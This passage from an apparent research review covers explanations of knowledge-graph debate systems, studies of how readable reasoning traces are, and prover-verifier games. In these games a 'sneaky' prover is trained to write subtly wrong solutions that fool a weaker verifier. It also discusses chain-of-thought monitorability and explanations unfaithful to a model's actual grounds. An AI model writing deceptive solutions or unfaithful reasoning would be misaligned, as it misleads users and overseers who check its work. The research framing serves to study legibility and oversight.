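Grouping by agent can mislead, though, since the judge may count a path listed under "for" as evidence against the claim. Grouping by the sign of the judge's score would fix this. Filtering can also mislead, because the judge's answer depends on all six paths. If the display leaves out three of them, the system should rerun the judge on the remaining three and warn the user if the answer changes. Nobody has tested the sorted display against the unsorted one with users.

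Pla Karidi and Pitoura (2024), in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders*, go further and merge several paths into one small graph. In their example, a system recommends three films by the director Theo Angelopoulos to the same person and explains each with its own path. The three paths have 13 links in total, and the merged explanation has six. To find it, their algorithm looks for a small tree that connects the person to all three films. It favours links that appear in the original paths by changing each link's weight to

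$$w(e) = w_0(e)\,(1 + \lambda\, s),$$

where $w_0(e)$ is the link's initial weight and $s$ measures how often it appears in the original paths. If $\lambda$ is zero, the original paths have no influence, and the algorithm writes a new explanation.

Even the published example of a merged explanation adds at least one link that is not in the recommender's original paths. It keeps seven nodes, and a tree with seven nodes needs six links, but the original paths contain only five links between those nodes. The added link is a small version of the added-premise problem.

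Pla Karidi and Pitoura showed 30 students five pairs of explanations each and asked which in each pair was more useful for making decisions. The students preferred the merged version 78.67% of the time, which matches 118 of 150 choices. The paper describes the figure as a share of participants, but no whole number of people out of 30 gives that percentage.

This result measures only preference, since the students made no decisions based on the explanations. In the paper's example pair, the films and links appear as codes, such as "item 2405" and "u2772". Nobody can judge from codes whether a reason is good, so the students may just have chosen the shorter text. The students also rated comprehensibility as the most useful quality of an explanation, but the description they read defined it largely as brevity.

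Merging would suit R2D2 because all six of its paths start at the same person. In the quiz question about the Austrian, the paths met at two films and Vienna, so a merged graph would have three main branches instead of six separate sentences. But R2D2's judge adds the paths one by one, so a fact that appears on two paths counts twice. A merged graph would have to show these counts, and which side each branch favours, to represent the judge's input fairly.

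### Turning paths into sentences

Language models can turn any of these paths into fluent text. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work for recommender systems that combine text, images and sound. One system, MMP-Refer, retrieves paths between a user and a product and gives a language model descriptions of the nodes on them. The model then writes sentences such as "this item is visually similar in style to items you have previously purchased". MMP-Refer also gives the model learned vectors that encode the surrounding graph, so the model, like R2D2's judge, has information that the reader lacks.

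For the Campbell path, a language model might write either of these:

> Mandela is friends with Naomi Campbell, who has dated Leonardo DiCaprio.

> Mandela moved in film circles. His close friend Naomi Campbell, an actor herself, was in a relationship with Leonardo DiCaprio.

The first sentence restates the path. The second adds that Campbell acts, that the friendship is close and that Mandela moved in film circles. The detail about film circles is the kind of link between evidence and claim that the reader was missing, so it makes the argument much more persuasive. But the language model added it, and the judge never received it. Kumar-Singh and colleagues argue more generally that explanations written by a language model have no built-in connection to the embedding model they describe, so they can't be used to inspect it.

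A simple safeguard is to convert the sentences back into triples and flag any triple that isn't on the path. This would catch "Campbell is an actor", but it might miss a vague phrase like "film circles", which doesn't correspond to any single triple. Human checks like those in *Rule2Text* could catch such additions, but they can't show whether any model used the rule.

Another approach is to train the recommender and its explanations together. Liang and colleagues describe a method that collects evidence, such as similar users and product attributes, and has a language model write an explanation from it. During training, a penalty based on removing evidence encourages the explanation to match what the prediction depends on. This addresses the right problem, because an explanation shouldn't cite evidence that makes no difference to the prediction. But the training doesn't guarantee that every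 sentence meets this standard, so an important decision would still need its own deletion test.

### Letting the user change the evidence

The last repair keeps the judge and gives the user some control over the arguments it receives. Hildebrandt and colleagues propose letting users add arguments the agents missed, as in their example of Obama's birthplace. They also suggest leaving out problematic arguments, and their conference paper mentions asking for more.

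R2D2's judge adds up the paths' contributions, so a program can easily remove one path and recompute the score. Suppose the six paths in the Mandela debate total 0.4, with the Campbell path contributing 1.2. Ignoring the ReLU step, the score is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, and the judge accepts the claim at a cut-off of 0.5. If the user removes the Campbell path as irrelevant, the total falls to −0.8 and the score to about 0.31, so the judge rejects the claim. This shows her that the decision depended on the Campbell path, which rewording the path could not show.

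Of all the repairs, this one reflects the judge's behavior most closely, because the judge produces the new answer from the edited evidence. However, a user can add only facts that the graph can express. She can add that Mandela was a president, but not that he never worked as an actor, because the graph has no relation for that.

Removing a path also doesn't remove the information behind it. Hildebrandt and colleagues hope that visible arguments will help users find biases in the data. Suppose a judge infers people's professions partly from their ethnicity, and a user deletes every path that mentions ethnicity. A path through the person's birthplace may still carry the same information in its vectors, so she would wrongly think she had removed the bias.

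Corrections also work only for facts on the path. If the graph lists a chef as an actor, an explainer might print this hidden error so that the user can spot it. But the judge would have to be retrained before deleting the triple had any effect, because the error is already in the chef's vector. An interface should make this clear, or the user may conclude that the judge took her correction into account and still gave the same answer.

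Requests for more arguments are easy to meet, because a second debate usually produces different paths. But a user who expects the claim to be true may keep asking until she sees a path she likes. Showing her the average score over all the debates so far, like the average Hildebrandt and colleagues computed in testing, would make this less likely. They didn't test any of these interactions with people, so we don't know whether users would remove the bad paths or only the ones they disagree with.

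## Training models to produce reasoning that a weaker reader can check

Language models have a version of the Campbell problem. Many of them write a *reasoning trace*, text in which they work on a question before answering it. Training mostly rewards the model for a right final answer, whatever the trace looks like, much as R2D2's training rewards an agent for any path that sways the judge. A user who reads the trace may find it rambling or opaque. Some researchers have therefore trained models to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, hoping that people will be able to check them too.

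### How people rated four kinds of trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace, both as training material for small models and as reading matter for people. Their questions were about overlapping periods in a person's life. One of them lists the jobs of a man named Morus Hasratyan and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The four kinds were:

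- *R1 traces*: the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model known for its long traces.
- *Summaries*: versions of the R1 traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
- *Explanations*: accounts of the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading R1's trace and answer.
- *Correct traces*: two statements that a program put together, one naming the time relation in the question (here "during") and one giving the fact that answers it.

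The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace, always followed by the right answer. Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The correct traces were among the worst for training.

They then paid 100 people to read traces, with 25 people for each kind of trace. Each person saw five questions with answers and traces, and rated them from 1 to 5.

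| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

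R1's traces did worst in every row, and their differences from the correct traces were statistically significant. (Bhambri and colleagues label the figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.31.) The traces that were most effective for training were therefore the hardest to read. Still, ratings of 3.3 to 3.5 are above the middle of the scale, so participants seem to have found R1's traces tiring rather than unintelligible.

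The correct traces also all follow the same two-sentence template. Anyone who had read one could anticipate the next, which gave them an advantage that has little to do with good reasoning. The ratings measure plausibility, and nobody in the study had to find a mistake, so the study doesn't show whether a reader would notice that a two-sentence trace cites the wrong job.

Such mistakes are common. In a longer paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same three researchers also trained models on deliberately wrong traces, which named the wrong time relation and an irrelevant fact but still ended in the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B then answered 63.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training without traces. But Llama-3.1-8B did better after training on correct traces (82.0%) than on wrong ones (79.3%), as did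 both small models on a set of real web-search questions.

A model's answer can be right even when its trace is wrong. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, 71.5% of the smallest Llama model's outputs combined a right answer with a wrong trace, and only 22.6% had both right. Bhambri and colleagues also found no significant association between right traces and right answers in two models trained on wrong traces. This doesn't establish that the two are independent, as they concluded, because a test can miss a weak association and one of the two results was not far from significance. But the figures are a good reason not to treat a clear trace as the model's grounds for its answer.

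### Measurements that use models as readers

Paying people to read traces is slow, so most recent measurements use other models as readers. The results vary enormously with the reader's task.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a strong model rate whether a person could follow a trace. DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 120B and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 all scored above 99%, and no trace scored below 50%. Yet people rated R1's traces lowest. The questions were different, which may explain some of the gap. But the rater was also checking for failures such as strange encodings instead of ordinary language, and a strong model can read thousands of words without getting frustrated. A score above 99% therefore means that the text is in readable language, but a user needs much more than that.

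*CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning shorter, uses a similar measure. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each estimate what percentage of a trace is meaningless or off topic, and the researchers average the three estimates. They instruct the raters not to judge whether the answer is correct, so a fluent trace with a false step could get a perfect score.

Roytburg and colleagues measure whether a trace helps a weaker model. They cut off a trace after the first 2% of its steps, then after 4%, and so on, and each time have the weaker model finish the problem. If $\mu(x)$ is the share of problems that the weaker model gets right after reading $x$% of the trace, the main score is the average

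$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x=2,4,\dots,100} \mu(x).$$

For simplicity, suppose there are only four cut-offs, and the weaker model is right 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time. The score is the average, 55%. A trace that only says "the answer is 5" would also score high, so the researchers also measure whether the help arrives evenly. The ranking barely changes when they use only the parts of a trace before the answer first appears.

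The researchers scored about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. The two most accurate models, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B, ranked 11th and 9th. The next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1, ranked first and third, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, a fairly weak trade-off.

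R1's third place matters more here. Its traces are long and repetitive, and small models benefit a lot from reading them and from training on them, but people rated the same kind of trace as exhausting. A trace that helps a weak model can apparently be bad for a person.

Outsiders can't run these tests on the leading closed models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning. Users of these models also read summaries. These are probably pleasant to read, since summaries of R1's traces scored about a point higher than the traces themselves. But a clear summary isn't evidence that the reasoning behind it is clear, or that the summary includes the step that went wrong.

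### A game between a prover and a verifier

All these methods measure text that a model has already learned to write. A prover-verifier game makes checkability part of the training. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed it for yes-or-no questions. A powerful network, the prover, sees the problem and sends a message. A weaker network, the verifier, reads the message and answers. The verifier's goal is to be right, while the prover's goal is to get a "yes" whether or not "yes" is true:

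$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = -\log p(y \mid x, z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prover}} = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the message, $y$ is the right answer and $p$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer. Each network is trained to minimize its own loss. When the right answer is "yes", both are trained toward the same answer, and when it is "no", the prover is trained to deceive the verifier. R2D2's supporting agent has much the same role as the prover, and Anil and colleagues list R2D2 among the related work.

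A good outcome has strict versions of the two properties from the Merlin-Arthur game. Some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes" (completeness), and no prover can convince it of a false one (soundness). Whether the game reaches this outcome depends on which player must commit to a strategy first. If the prover fixes how it writes messages and the verifier then chooses how to read them, any difference between messages for true and false cases would help the verifier. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that contain no information, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

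If the verifier commits first, the prover will look for anything that the verifier's rule accepts. The prover can exploit a careless rule, so the verifier's best choice is one that accepts real proofs and nothing else. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and when the players see the problem. A stable outcome guarantees completeness and soundness in only two of them, and in both the verifier must choose its rule before anyone sees the problem. The proof assumes that a complete and sound rule exists and that the players find the stable outcome. In practice, the researchers trained the prover and verifier networks in alternation and checked the result afterwards.

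A verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to recognise some habit in the prover's false messages. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser, without the prover, to search directly for the most convincing message. This kind of check is useful well beyond this game.

In one experiment, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue cells containing one plus sign. The verifier had to name the plus sign's colour after looking at only the part of the image that the prover pointed it to. A verifier trained in the game had a precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) of 1.0 against a further-trained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0 against both. This 0 can't be precision, because that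 verifier accepted every true case. It is more likely the share of false cases that the verifier rejected, which the researchers call specificity elsewhere. If so, the verifier accepted every false case.

The same attack would be easy to run on R2D2. An engineer would freeze the judge, keep training the supporting agent only on false claims, and count how many the judge then accepts. A large increase would mean the judge's accuracy had depended on the agents' habits and not only on the content of their paths.

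### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school word problems. Their prover writes a full solution, so it has to find the answer as well as argue for it. Their definition of completeness therefore requires the prover's solutions to be correct and the verifier to accept them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. They try to get closer to both properties but don't expect either to hold perfectly.

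Both models come from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier has about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on solutions with known labels, half of them correct. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones for the same problem.
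2. The prover trains against this verifier. For each problem, its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it should write an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round. Only the collection of solutions grows, so a solution that fooled the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example in the next.

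The reward compares several solutions to the same problem in the same role. If $V'$ is a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score in the group, then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution suits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. Suppose three helpful solutions score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for an average of 0.5. The first has $V' = 1.5$ and earns 1.5 if it is correct, but loses 1.5 if it is wrong. The other two each lose 1, even if correct, because they are not convincing enough.

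The researchers also tried giving the prover the verifier's score whenever the solution suited its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked worse, although it sounds more natural. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn who had written a solution without checking it, a problem similar to label leakage. With the reward described above, a tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did no better than guessing in the last round.

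The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover got Shawna's age right and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking the multiplication, but has to go back to the problem to catch the second.

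The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers from scratch to attack verifiers from different rounds. Among verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, only the one from the initial round was fooled within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth of that size were still vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until round 4.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

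To test whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback on their judgements. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

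In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors checking its solutions as checking those of less heavily trained models.

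Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster from round to round. By the last round they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and was easy to read but often wrong. The game therefore let the model become much more accurate while its writing stayed about as clear as it was at the start.

The 45-second limit probably exaggerates the difference, because a long solution is hard to judge that quickly even if every step is clear. The experiment had no group with unlimited time for comparison. However, many real users are also in a hurry.

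The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors became worse at spotting them over the rounds, as one would expect if solutions that fool the verifier also fool people. However, the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results, as the researchers acknowledge. If the decline is real, the training that keeps a model's solutions readable also teaches it to write wrong ones that people miss, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts.

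### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was clear but less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it got about 60% correct, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. This gap is called the *legibility tax*. OpenAI says that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which would mean that the original model got about 40% right.

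Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax might be avoidable. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested having a separate model write the explanation, much as a person solving a hard problem makes false starts and then writes a clean version.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained the *solver*, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only for correctness and then kept it fixed. A *translator*, which starts from the same base model, rewrites the solver's solution for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it has to reach the same answer as the solver, and in the sneaky role it has to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove a result like those for the earlier games: with the verifier moving first, the outcome is stable if and only if the translator always keeps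 the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

The solver makes mistakes, so the faithful translator often has to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee reverse the translator's reward in these cases, penalizing it when its version of the wrong solution is more convincing than average. This rewards writing that lets the verifier see the error.

On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

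| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is not very surprising, because the translator only has to copy the answer. Whether its solutions are easy to check is a harder question, and Kim and Lee had no people check them.

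The comparison with the ordinary game is also shaky. Their version of it kept only about a quarter of the improvement from training for correctness, whereas OpenAI's kept half. They used much smaller models, changed several details of the method, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

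One published example casts doubt on the translator's clarity. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. Before the game, the translator's version was wordy but ended with the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gives yesterday's 42 books, calculates today's 126, and then states "Answer: 168" without the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but ends with "Answer: 126 books". Kim and Lee describe the shorter version as getting straight to the point, but it omits the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

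Readers can add 42 and 126 themselves, so the omission does no harm here. But the training gives the translator no incentive to include a step that the verifier doesn't need. On harder problems, a translator could learn to leave out steps that its verifier can supply but its human readers can't, as R2D2's agents leave out Campbell's profession.

Kim and Lee also use "faithful" narrowly, to mean that the translator's answer matches the solver's. Their prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. The translator can therefore give a valid argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer.

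### When a small model can stand in for a person

Prover-verifier training relies on a small model having roughly the same trouble with a solution as a person has. This seems to have been true in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, at least for the helpful solutions. Grade-school mathematics is a favourable case because the problem contains every fact the reader needs, and any mistake, whether in a calculation or in how the solution uses the problem, is on the page. The verifier reads the same words as the contractor, and it returns to its original weights every round, which makes it hard for the prover and verifier to develop a private code over time.

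The judge in a graph debate differs in all these ways, since it reads vectors instead of words and keeps training alongside the agents. If its vectors already encode that Campbell acts, training doesn't reward an agent for stating that fact, so the agent doesn't learn to include it.

The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. Kirchner and colleagues found that when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with repeated phrases. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar verifier. The researchers caution that better settings might have fixed either problem. The range that worked is specific to those models, and nobody knows where a person would fall on the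 same scale.

Other results suggest that small models and people can respond quite differently:

- R1's traces helped weak models more than most other models' traces did, but people gave them the lowest ratings.
- In Carro and colleagues' debates, people's accuracy rose, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell sharply.
- Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on the verifier's score alone, without roles. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly. This result comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only suggestive.
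- Roytburg and colleagues found that their score helped predict whether a weak model could verify a trace in mathematics or logic, but the effect was weaker when the trace depended on facts. Evidence paths consist entirely of facts.

None of these is a direct test of transfer, because the people and the models usually had different tasks. Direct evidence is still thin. Kim and Lee repeated the training but not the human test. In discussing this work, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites only Kirchner and colleagues for a benefit to human raters, and that benefit comes from one dataset and one family of models. The 2026 paper also warns that a person may misjudge a check even when told exactly which check to make. A proof that no prover can fool an ideal verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that no prover can fool a person.

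For graph debates, an engineer could try a judge closer to the human reader, such as a small language model that reads each path as text and restarts from its original weights every round. People's names would be replaced by "Person A", "Person B" and so on, because a language model may know about Campbell's films. The Campbell path would then read "Person A has a friend, Person B, who has dated Person C", which is no reason to think that Person A acts. An agent would do better with "Person A has a friend, Person B, who is an actor", and a human reader would get the same premise. A fair test would show people paths from this system and from the original R2D2, with equal numbers of true and false claims, and compare their decisions.

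The new judge would probably be less accurate, because it would lose whatever the vectors encode. Kim and Lee's method could avoid this loss by keeping the accurate judge and training a separate model to write a checkable argument for its answer. This works well in mathematics, where a valid solution is a reason to accept the answer no matter who wrote it. But a path through a knowledge graph rarely proves its claim, so the user also needs to know what the judge relied on. The separate model's argument, like a premise printed only for the reader, might not show that.
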